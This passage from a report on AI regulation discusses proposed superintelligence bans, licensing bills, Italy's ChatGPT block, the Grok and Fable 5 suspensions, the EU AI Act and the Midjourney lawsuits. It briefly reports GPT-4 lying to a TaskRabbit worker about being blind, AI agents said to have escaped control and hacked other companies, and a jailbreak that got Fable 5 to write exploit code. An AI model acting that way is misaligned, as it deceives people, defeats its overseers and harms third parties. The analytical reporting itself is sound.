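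The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Tom's Guide adds that officials could order companies to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or render it inoperative. The sponsors therefore seem to expect that some systems with a precursor trait can be repaired and put back into use. This makes the September change of definition more important. If an official had concluded that GPT-6 Astra matched people across a broad range of tasks, the earlier wording would have required its destruction, whatever safeguards OpenAI offered to add.

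However, removing a capability usually means retraining the model, and the pause forbids modifying or fine-tuning a covered system. The department's orders presumably override that rule, but the department might not yet have anyone to issue them during the pause.

### Britain's test of state authority

The British Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill defines its target by what a system could do to the authority of the state, not by comparison with human intelligence. Miotti's organisation, ControlAI, drew up the bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a news item from the law firm Pinsent Masons. The bill aims to prevent the development of such systems "within the UK and beyond".

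This kind of test avoids some of the difficulties with the American definition. A court would not have to choose between the average adult and the best specialist as the standard of comparison, or count domains. A machine that could defeat the police, the armed forces and the courts would be dangerous even if it were bad at other tasks. The test is close to the American bill's clause about overthrowing the federal government, but in Britain it would be the only test.

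The British test is much harder to carry out, because officials can't directly test whether a system could overthrow the state. They would have to estimate its power from abilities they can measure separately, such as breaking into networks, persuading people and carrying out a plan over several weeks. They would probably end up with something like the American list of precursors, but in guidance instead of the statute. The result would also depend on the state's defences, so a banned system could become legal without being changed if the government improved the security of its own networks.

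The bill was due for its second reading, the first debate on its principles, on Friday 13 November. It is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual member of Parliament (MP) rather than the government. Pinsent Masons notes that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. MPs usually debate them on a limited number of Fridays, and opponents can often stop one by talking until the sitting ends. Ministers had rejected Sobel's bill in September, so he could not count on them for extra time.

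### Three systems, tested in turn

GPT-4, Midjourney and GPT-6.2 Astra fare very differently under these tests. The table gives the most likely result for each.

| Test | GPT-4 | Midjourney 8.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks (US summary, 3 September) | Arguable | No | Probably |
| Exceeds humans across most domains (US announcement, 23 September) | No | No | Depends on which humans |
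| Could disempower humanity or overthrow the government (US) | No | No | Probably not |
| Displays a precursor characteristic (US) | Yes, on a literal reading | Only on a strained reading | Probably several |
| Took at least 10^25 operations to train (US) | Probably, at about 2×10^25 | Unknown, probably not | Figure unpublished, almost certainly |
| Could threaten the authority of the state (UK) | No | No | Probably not |

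GPT-4 arguably falls under the earlier American definition. In 2023 OpenAI reported that the model scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, and it did well on many other academic tests. A prosecutor could have argued that those tests covered "a broad range" of tasks. The results would not have been enough under the later wording, because most cognitive work requires more than passing exams, and GPT-4 was poor at long projects and often stated falsehoods with confidence.

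GPT-4 would also fail the deception test if a court read it literally. Before its release, evaluators gave the model the goal of getting past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It asked a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit for help. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The evaluators had set the task and helped with parts of it, so the episode doesn't show that GPT-4 had plans of its own, but the test is only whether a system has the capacity to deceive humans. Under that reading, possessing GPT-4 would be illegal, even though almost nobody now regards it as close to superintelligence.

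Midjourney is too narrow to meet any of the definitions. Its pictures can deceive people, as one of the Pope in a white coat did in 2023, but it is usually the person posting the picture who deceives them, by not saying where it came from. To apply a ban to Midjourney for deception, a court would have to treat a tool for making convincing pictures as a system that itself deceives humans, and then accept that this ability could lead to superintelligence.

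Midjourney, Inc. has not published the training compute for its models, so nobody outside the company can say exactly how much version 8.2 used. A rough comparison is Stable Diffusion, a rival image generator from 2022, whose developers reported that its first version took about 150,000 hours of computing on A100 chips. Even if each chip had run constantly at its theoretical maximum of 312 trillion operations a second, the total would have been about 1.7×10^23 operations, around one-sixtieth of the American limit. Midjourney's newer models may well have used more, but they would have needed far more to fall under the pause, which is unlikely but not impossible.

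OpenAI has not given a compute figure for GPT-6.2 Astra either, but the model very likely used at least 10^25 operations, since xAI had already exceeded 10^26 with Grok-3 nearly two years before, in early 2025. It is harder to tell whether Astra displays a precursor characteristic. OpenAI rates the model "high" for AI self-improvement, and its agents broke into another company's systems that summer.

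Astra's safeguards complicate the answer because the rule applies to systems that "display" a trait, and a model can have an ability but refuse to use it for ordinary customers. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. If a model that refuses to use an ability does not "display" it, Fable might be legal and Mythos illegal. If only the underlying ability counts, Anthropic could not lawfully possess the model from which it makes both.

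Whether Astra falls under the British test, or the American clause about disempowering humanity, depends on a judgement about danger. Amodei fears that a swarm of agents could take over the internet. Someone who believed such a takeover would leave the government unable to function could expect the next generation of models to meet the British test. An official who expected engineers to restore the networks within a week would disagree, and neither could prove their view by experiment.

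### Would the bill outlaw existing AI?

Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would criminalise AI that companies already use, and he relies mainly on the sponsors' own words. In their announcement of 23 September, Sanders and Casar complained that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list of precursors. Schlangen reasons that if the sponsors are right, their bill would make these models illegal.

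Some of the evidence about research comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In early November 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

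For a rough calculation from the second estimate, suppose Anthropic's models used to improve by one unit a month and now improve by two. If AI accounts for more than half of the additional unit, the models would be improving by less than one and a half units a month without it. AI would therefore have raised the rate of progress by more than a third, and if it accounted for all of the additional unit, it would have doubled the rate. People would disagree about whether an increase of a third counts as "greatly" accelerating research, and Schlangen concedes that it is debatable whether even the doubling does.

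He thinks the word "automate" settles the matter anyway, since it has no "greatly" in front of it. This is less certain than he suggests, because the bill refers to automating "the process" of AI research and development, which could mean the whole process, from choosing a question to judging the results. METR measured progress on tasks with a clear goal, and a laboratory can speed up on such tasks while people still make the important decisions. If the bill means the whole process, Anthropic's models would not yet have the trait. Reading it to mean any part of the process is too broad, because that would include the software programmers have used for well over a decade to choose a model's settings automatically, and nobody thinks those programs are precursors to superintelligence.

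METR's estimate is for a whole company, which combines thousands of people, several models and a huge supply of chips, whereas the bill forbids an individual system with the capacity to automate or accelerate research. A court would also have to decide how much of the acceleration came from a particular model.

Schlangen's case is stronger on hacking. The word "greatly" does not qualify this ability, and a court would not have to decide where a process begins and ends. According to the press release of 3 September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. A developer could argue about safeguards, but could hardly deny that the underlying models were capable of hacking.

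Schlangen is therefore probably right about the leading general-purpose models, although his best example is not the one he discusses most. His argument does not apply to most AI on the market. Midjourney would very likely remain legal, as would the many narrow tools that companies use to read X-rays or detect fraud.

The precursor rule also conflicts with the pause. Under the pause, GPT-6.2 Astra may stay on sale because OpenAI has already released it. Accounts of the bill mention no such exception to the precursor rule, which covers possession as well as deployment. If Astra displays a precursor, OpenAI could comply with the pause by leaving the model unmodified and still break the law by keeping it. Perhaps the sponsors wanted a lenient rule for large models in general and a strict one for dangerous models. In that case, hundreds of millions of people could lose a service they use now,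 which is not obvious from Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI.

### Casar's "skinny bill"

The sponsors regard the overlap with current models as intentional. Casar said when he introduced the bill that it would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". If existing models have such capabilities, he wants companies to remove them. This answers the complaint that the bill would affect existing AI, but not that its wording covers more than the sponsors describe.

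The phrase "instead of humans" is narrower than the bill, which also covers AI that greatly accelerates research while people stay in charge of it. On a press call the same day, Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes as models building more advanced versions of themselves "without human input". Few people claim that any laboratory works entirely without human input today, so Schlangen's argument about automated research would have been much weaker if the bill had used those words.

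In November Casar proposed something closer to that. A day after METR published its assessment, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on RSI would be a really important priority for the new Congress and might even win Republican support. He said "we cannot just allow RSI to go unabated" until people have better control of the situation. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, he referred to the larger bill, which does not define the term.

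A narrow bill would be easier to explain to the public and would leave most products alone. It would restrict only the use of models to build better models, so it would not affect Midjourney, and people could still use GPT-4 or GPT-6.2 Astra for letters, lessons and ordinary programming. Casar's condition, "until we have better control", would also make the narrow bill a pause on one research method, whereas the larger bill's prohibition is permanent.

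A rule limiting the use of AI in AI research would have to specify how much human involvement is enough. A rule that only required a person in the process would be easy to satisfy, since a company could have an employee approve each experiment with a click. A rule against all AI assistance would stop programmers from using tools that many now depend on. A rule in between might require human researchers to choose the experiments and be able to explain the results, and inspectors would then need access to the company's records to check. The rule would also have to cover internal models, because a company can improve its AI for months before it releases anything.

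### The licensing bills of December

Some organisations that worry about superintelligence have not supported the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking the danger seriously but that "a more measured approach" was necessary. By the first week of December, members of Congress had produced three bills that might fit this description. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws.

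Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a full licensing law, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. It would still be a considerable change, since developers can currently decline to show their models to the government. Independent organisations would carry out the checks under both MONITOR and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which is the least prescriptive of the bills and contains no binding federal safety standards.

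The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release and before internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties.

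The SAFE AI draft also deals with recursive self-improvement without having to define it. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies limit how fast capabilities grow or the resources that go into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Casar's skinny bill would need a definition that Congress could agree on in advance, while SAFE AI would let CAISI officials set the level of oversight and change it as they learned more.

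Under all three bills, an official could block one model and leave its competitors alone. The government could refuse to allow a successor to GPT-6.2 Astra because the model had failed a test, without deciding whether it was a superintelligence. Legislators would avoid having to define superintelligence, but they would give whoever ran the regulator a great deal of power. A cautious official might refuse every new frontier model, which would amount to a pause. One who shared Trump's wish to "encourage" superintelligence might approve a system that the ban's supporters consider fatal, since none of the bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, contains an outright prohibition.

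SAFE AI would also start slowly. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other measures would take effect eighteen months later, or in August 2028 if the president signed the bill in February 2027. That delay is longer than the thirteen months OpenAI needed to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

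## What happened when governments blocked AI services already in use?

None of the American or British bills is law yet, so the best evidence about restricting AI comes from governments that have blocked services people were already using. Italy became the first Western country to do this in spring 2023, when its data protection authority stopped ChatGPT. Economists have studied that block more closely than any later one.

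### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault at OpenAI exposed some users' conversations and some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order against the company. The rest of the authority's board ratified the order on 8 April, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

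The Garante made four complaints, none of which concerned how capable the model was. The two main ones, which VareseNews (2023) reprinted from the Garante's press release, were that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and had no legal basis for gathering personal data in bulk to train its models. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) restates the other two, which were that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people and that OpenAI did nothing to check users' ages, although it offered the service only to people over 13.

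The Garante based the order on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which allows an authority to limit or ban the processing of personal data. A chatbot can't answer an Italian user without processing what that user types, so an order about data was enough to close the service. OpenAI cut off users in Italy and said it was willing to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, so the Garante did not have to block anything itself. A company that defies such an order risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

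On 11 April the Garante set out its conditions and offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met them by the end of the month. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, about four weeks after it went offline in Italy. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* lists the main changes: OpenAI made its privacy policy and existing opt-out form easier to find, and added a form that people in the EU could use to refuse training on their personal data. It also asked Italian users to confirm that they were adults, or were at least 13 and had a parent's consent.

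OpenAI did not retrain the model. It told the Garante that it had no technical way to correct false statements about people, and offered to delete the information instead. The regulator got better notices and forms, but the system that returned to Italy was as capable as before and just as likely to make things up.

### The fine that a court annulled

The investigation continued after the service returned. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis, and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025).

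OpenAI challenged the decision in the Court of Rome, which suspended it on 21 March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The judge, Damiana Colla, decided the case on a single question of jurisdiction. She did not examine whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026).

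Jurisdiction became complicated when OpenAI's Irish subsidiary took over the service for European users in February 2024, nine months before the fine. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment normally leads any case that crosses borders. OpenAI had no European establishment when the Garante blocked ChatGPT, so any national authority could act at that time.

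Italian law allows no ordinary appeal in data protection cases, so the Garante could only turn to the Court of Cassation, the country's highest court, and it is unclear whether it has done so. Unless that court reopens the matter, no judge will have ruled on whether the complaints behind the 2023 block were justified. Repeating the block would also be harder, because the Garante would now have to leave the case to Ireland's regulator or use an emergency procedure that lets a national authority act alone for at most three months.

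### Programmers without ChatGPT

The block was useful to economists because it was sudden and affected only one country. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they could compare Italians with similar people in neighbouring countries before and after the block, and attribute any new gap between them to the loss of ChatGPT. Programmers were the obvious group to study because many of them publish their work on GitHub, a website that records the time of every change.

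*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) followed more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. It reported that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the block and then recovered, but this figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download. On a typical day, about 2.4% of the users who named an employer or other organisation published a release, and the block cut this by 1.2 percentage points for the Italians among them. The paper found no significant change in its other measures of output, or among users who named no organisation.

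A year later the same economists replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at the four working days on either side of the block. This time they found no significant effect on overall output, but Italians closed fewer "issues", which are reported faults or tasks. The chance that a user closed one on a given day fell by about a third from a baseline of 1.4%.

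Less experienced programmers seemed to do better without ChatGPT. In the first two business days of the block, they were about 10% more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. The effect shrank later in the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT at the time made mistakes that beginners missed and then spent hours fixing, though they say it may simply have distracted them.

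The finding about quantity is weak. The economists tested ten outcomes on four groups of users, and a few of those forty tests will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the increase in beginners' output was no longer significant at the usual 5% level on any of the three measures of output, though the increase in accepted changes still was. They also defined "less experienced" roughly, counting anyone who opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later.

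The effect looks different over a longer period. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week block to four weeks after it. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, measured by new projects, saved changes and proposed changes, and reduced the uptake of new programming languages by 8.4%. When the service returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code and discussing problems rose by 9.6%.

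Bonabi and colleagues found that beginners lost the most productivity, which is close to the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found. Both could be right if beginners gained for a few days from working without a chatbot, then lost over the following weeks as they met problems they could not solve alone. A four-day window is too short to show that later loss. The longer study is therefore the better guide to what a lasting ban would do, although unrelated events had more time to affect one country and not another.

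If output is roughly proportional to working time, a 6.4% loss over four weeks is a little more than one working day per programmer. Italian programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on OpenAI's technology, throughout the block. A similar block would probably cause a larger loss now, because programmers depend much more on such tools than they did in March 2023, when ChatGPT was only four months old.

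### VPNs, Tor and PizzaGPT

OpenAI enforced the block by refusing connections from Italy. People could still connect through a virtual private network (VPN), a service that routes traffic through another country, and Italian websites soon published instructions.

Kreitmeir and Raschky measured interest in VPNs with Google search data for 25 EU countries. They used the other countries to estimate how many searches Italians would have made without the block. On Monday 3 April, the first working day after the block, searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than this estimate, on a scale where a country's busiest day counts as 100. The difference faded over the next three days and averaged about 21 points for the week. People may have stopped searching because they had found a VPN or because they had given up.

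The economists therefore also looked at Tor, a free network that hides where a user is connecting from. The number of Italians using its ordinary entry points barely changed. The number using "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder for websites to recognise and refuse, rose by about 9% and stayed higher all week. This is better evidence that people got round the block, but few people use Tor. The economists also had no daily figures for VPN use, so the share of Italian users who kept their access is unknown.

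Evasion of the block was probably less common at work than at home, since many companies forbid VPNs and Tor on their machines. Bonabi and colleagues checked whether VPNs or rival chatbots could have distorted their results and concluded that this was unlikely. Their estimate of lost productivity suggests that many people did not get around the block.

Some Italians could reach OpenAI's models without hiding their location. OpenAI kept selling developers access to its models, and within days an Italian programmer had used this to launch PizzaGPT, a website that passed users' questions to the model behind ChatGPT. Microsoft's Bing search engine, whose chatbot was based on GPT-4, also remained available.

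### Share prices and analysts

The largest estimate of the block's cost comes from the stock market. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in Italian companies whose business was more exposed to the technology performed about 9% worse during the block than shares in less exposed ones. WashU's *How Italy's ChatGPT ban hurt businesses, economy* reports that companies in the most exposed industries, such as professional and technical services, returned 8.7% less than similar European stocks, and that the effect was greater for small and new companies.

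This is too large for four weeks without a chatbot to explain. Even if every employee of such a company had lost 6.4% of their output for a month, the company would have lost only about half a percent of its output for the year, and a share price reflects many years of profits. Investors may have feared that Italy would keep restricting AI, or something else may have hurt the same companies that month. If fear of further restrictions was the cause, the announcement did more damage than the lost access did.

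A later paper by the same researchers, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), made a tighter comparison between financial analysts in Italy and abroad who covered the same company, so that bad news about the company would affect both groups. During the block, the Italian analysts' reports showed fewer signs of AI-written text, and the analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts than their foreign colleagues. The block evidently reduced AI use even among people who could have bought a VPN for a few euros a month.

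### DeepSeek and Grok

The Garante used the same kind of order against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that millions of people had downloaded within days. At the end of January 2025, it restricted the processing of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies that run the service (Garante Privacy, 2026). The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before.

OpenAI had cooperated, but DeepSeek's companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante therefore had nobody to bargain with, and it is unclear whether its restriction has formally ended. It also could not stop people in Italy from using the model itself, because DeepSeek had already published the weights of R1, its best model, and Microsoft was offering R1 to its own customers before the Garante acted. An Italian company could use the model on Microsoft's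 computers without sending any data to China. That was acceptable for a regulator worried about privacy, but the restriction would have achieved almost nothing if the worry had been that the model itself was dangerous.

Around the new year of 2026, users of Musk's social network X were getting xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs. Indonesia blocked Grok over these images on 10 January, and Malaysia did so a day later. Both governments relied on laws about unlawful online content rather than on privacy law.

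On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The Philippines still blocked Grok within the next two days. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access before the end of January, and Indonesia did so on 1 February on condition that X kept its promises. The blocks were easy to get round because the governments had told internet providers to block Grok but not X, where Grok also answers questions through its own account. Other countries used investigations and laws about particular images instead of blocking the service.

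### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

The American government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 differed from all of these because officials were worried about what the model could do. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and supplied Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, it received an order to cut off access for every foreign national, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

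The Department of Commerce issued the order, as *Fable's Return and Fallout* notes, using export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. These rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could legally have kept their access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

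Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got past Fable's safeguards. The model identified several weaknesses in software and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses, and that every model tested could write the same code. Anthropic complained that the government would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if it applied this standard to everyone.

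If these tests are right, the order denied attackers very little, because they could have used another model. But the tests are the company's own, and the government had a reason to worry about even a small bypass. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Since Fable is the same model, only the safeguards kept that ability from the public, and Anthropic admits it probably can't make any safeguard perfect.

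Mythos came back first, although it was the more dangerous version. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore it to selected American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than a hundred companies and agencies. The government lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and users worldwide regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, and these then go to an older model. *Claude Fable 5 est de retour dans le monde entier* (Nic007, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to reconsider.

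### Blocking a service and stopping a model

In each case officials named a provider or its product, so they did not have to define a class of AI systems. ChatGPT, Grok and Fable 5 returned within about a month because the companies were losing users and could fix what officials had complained about. OpenAI added forms, X restricted a feature and Anthropic trained a filter. DeepSeek denied that the law applied to it and made no such deal with officials.

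A company would have much less to offer regulators if a ban targeted what its model can do. Fable 5 is the only one of the four cases where capability was the issue, and the government accepted a better filter even though the model's capabilities were unchanged. Under the precursor rule in Sanders and Casar's bill, a filter might not be enough. The quick returns of 2023 and 2026 are therefore weak evidence that a company could soon satisfy the American bill and resume sales.

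The evidence on evasion does not transfer easily to a ban on training either. A VPN lets an Italian reach a model already running in another country, but training a new model takes thousands of chips, which a VPN cannot provide. The rate at which users evade a service block therefore does not show whether laboratories could evade a training ban. Even if few users got around the block, laboratories might still get around the ban, because they have far more money and more to gain.

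None of these governments tried to stop anyone from developing a model. Italy's order did not restrict OpenAI's work in California, so the company could keep training new models throughout April 2023. The Fable directive came closest to interfering with development, because Anthropic's foreign staff lost access to the company's best models. A longer ban might have slowed work on the next model, but the directive lasted only eighteen days, and by November Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2.

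## Can the law forbid what a chatbot or image generator does, or have the model withdrawn?

The governments that blocked ChatGPT, Grok and Fable 5 shut off a whole service because of a few things it did. Legislators can instead leave a service available and forbid particular uses or outputs. The European Union has done this since February 2025, and on 2 December 2026 it added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. In the United States, artists and film studios are suing Midjourney over copyright, and a judge could in principle order the company to change or destroy its models.

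### The eight original prohibitions

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, bans a short list of practices, two of which could apply to a chatbot. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Prohibited AI Practices*, nobody may sell or use a system that manipulates or deceives people, or one that exploits their age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The company need not intend the distortion. A chatbot that detected a customer's dementia and talked him into a ruinous loan would be a fairly clear violation. Ordinary sales talk would not violate either ban, since the customer can still make an informed decision.

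Article 5 also forbids social scoring, which is rating people on their behaviour or personality and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or more harshly than their behaviour justifies. Police may not use AI to predict from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime, but they may use it to help assess a suspect whom facts already connect to an offence.

The other four prohibitions mostly concern faces and bodies. Companies may not build face-recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. Employers and schools may not use AI to read people's emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. No one may use biometric data to infer a person's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation. Police may not run live face recognition in public places, except to find missing people, prevent terrorist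 attacks or locate suspects in serious crimes.

None of these rules bans a model for what it can do. GPT-6.2 Astra can probably tell from a recording that a worker sounds unhappy, and OpenAI may still sell it. An employer who used it to monitor the moods of call-center staff would break the law.

The Act binds "providers", who develop a system or market it under their own name, and "deployers", who use one in their work. It also applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. NBC Los Angeles' *EU kicks off landmark AI law enforcement* pointed out that this is more than the GDPR allows. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

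### The ban on undressing apps

In 2026, the member states and the European Parliament each added a ban on sexual deepfakes to the European Commission's November 2025 draft amendments to the AI Act, after people had used Grok to sexualise photographs of real people, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Since 2 December, nobody may sell or professionally use AI to make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A similar rule covers child sexual abuse material, with an exception for work such as criminal investigations and safety testing.

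Almost any good image generator could produce such pictures if its developer did nothing to stop it. The law therefore forbids selling a system in two situations, set out in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The first is when the system's intended purpose is to make the material, as with an app advertised for undressing people in photos. The second is when the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Midjourney could stay on sale under this test if its filters reliably blocked such requests and the company fixed the filters when users got round them. The law firm William Fry doubts that a provider could rely on its terms of use alone (*AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline*, 2026).

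The ban does not cover every kind of image in the scandal that prompted it. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a report by Politico, says Grok's fake images included one of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. The regulation excludes partly nude pictures that show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity, so a generator could probably still make that image. It also excludes cartoons. The digital rights advocate Belén Luna Sanz objects that requiring the person shown to be identifiable gives victims a higher standard to meet, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026).

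The ban also doesn't cover a teenager who uses an app at home to digitally undress a classmate's photograph, because the Act exempts purely personal use of AI. National criminal law may still apply to him. The EU's main target is the company that sold him the app, but its fine could be small. For smaller companies, the maximum fine is 7% of annual revenue or €35 million, whichever is lower. If the app brought in €2 million a year, the maximum would be €140,000. Midjourney is too large for this rule, so the higher figure would apply. Film studios have put its 2024 revenue at $300 million, and 7% of that is $21 million, so its maximum fine would be €35 million.

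A separate rule covers artificial content that is legal. By 2 December, generators already on the market had to start marking their output in a machine-readable way. Midjourney may still make a lifelike picture of the Pope, but software should be able to recognise it as artificial. The fine for breaking this rule is up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

### No known fines

No authority is known to have fined anyone under Article 5, although its first prohibitions took effect twenty-two months ago. Denmark's digital agency has finished its first inspections for prohibited practices, including some in telemarketing, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026). The Commission's AI Office first used its investigative powers on 29 August 2026, but it asked developers about model security and training data, not about Article 5, according to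 Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

Part of the reason is that many countries were slow to appoint anyone to enforce the law. UA.News reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had no regulator fifteen months after the deadline, and that eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. On the day the new ban began, the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation could still reach nine of the ten undressing websites most popular in the EU. One day is too soon to judge a law, but the operators had known the date since July and were evidently not deterred.

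Many of these operators are outside the EU and can ignore the Commission more easily than Apple can, so the Commission also targeted the companies that lead users to them. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced requests for information to Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta. The Commission made these requests under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which it had already used in January to open an investigation of X over Grok.

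Officials can order AI systems off the market as well as impose fines. The AI Office has this power over the systems it supervises, which probably include Grok because it is built into a very large platform. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to restrict market access for a general-purpose model itself (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It has not yet publicly used that power.

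### The lawsuits against Midjourney

The artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Midjourney, Stability AI and the art website DeviantArt in a federal court in San Francisco in January 2023. They accused the companies of using billions of pictures from the internet to build image generators without asking the people who made them. They wanted damages and an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the claims that October but let the artists amend them, and in August 2024 he allowed the main copyright claims to go ahead. The timetable set in 2025 put the trial in April 2027. No judgment had been reported by early December 2026.

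Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in Los Angeles in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed that September. Their complaints cover the images Midjourney produces as well as those it was trained on, since users could ask for Darth Vader or Superman and get a recognisable likeness. Midjourney answers that training on publicly available images is fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. It also accuses the studios of training their own AI in the same way, according to Engadget's *Midjourney wants the Hollywood studios that sued it to show the court*. A magistrate judge let the studios withhold most of the documents Midjourney sought about this, and in July 2026 the company asked the court to overturn that decision.

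Part of the dispute is whether Midjourney or the user who typed the prompt copied Superman. The studios argue that Midjourney is liable either way because it encouraged its users. Lidgett (2026) reported in *Midjourney Seeks To Narrow Disney AI Copyright Claims* that the company asked the court in July 2026 to drop the claims about users' infringement. It relied on a March Supreme Court decision that limited internet providers' liability for what their customers copy. The studios replied that the decision still lets them sue a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Moreno (2026) in *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Clough (2026) reported in *Midjourney Fights Uphill To Trim Studios' AI Infringement Suit* that on 23 November the judge indicated he was inclined to agree with the studios, partly because the two sides dispute how Midjourney's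 public image gallery works.

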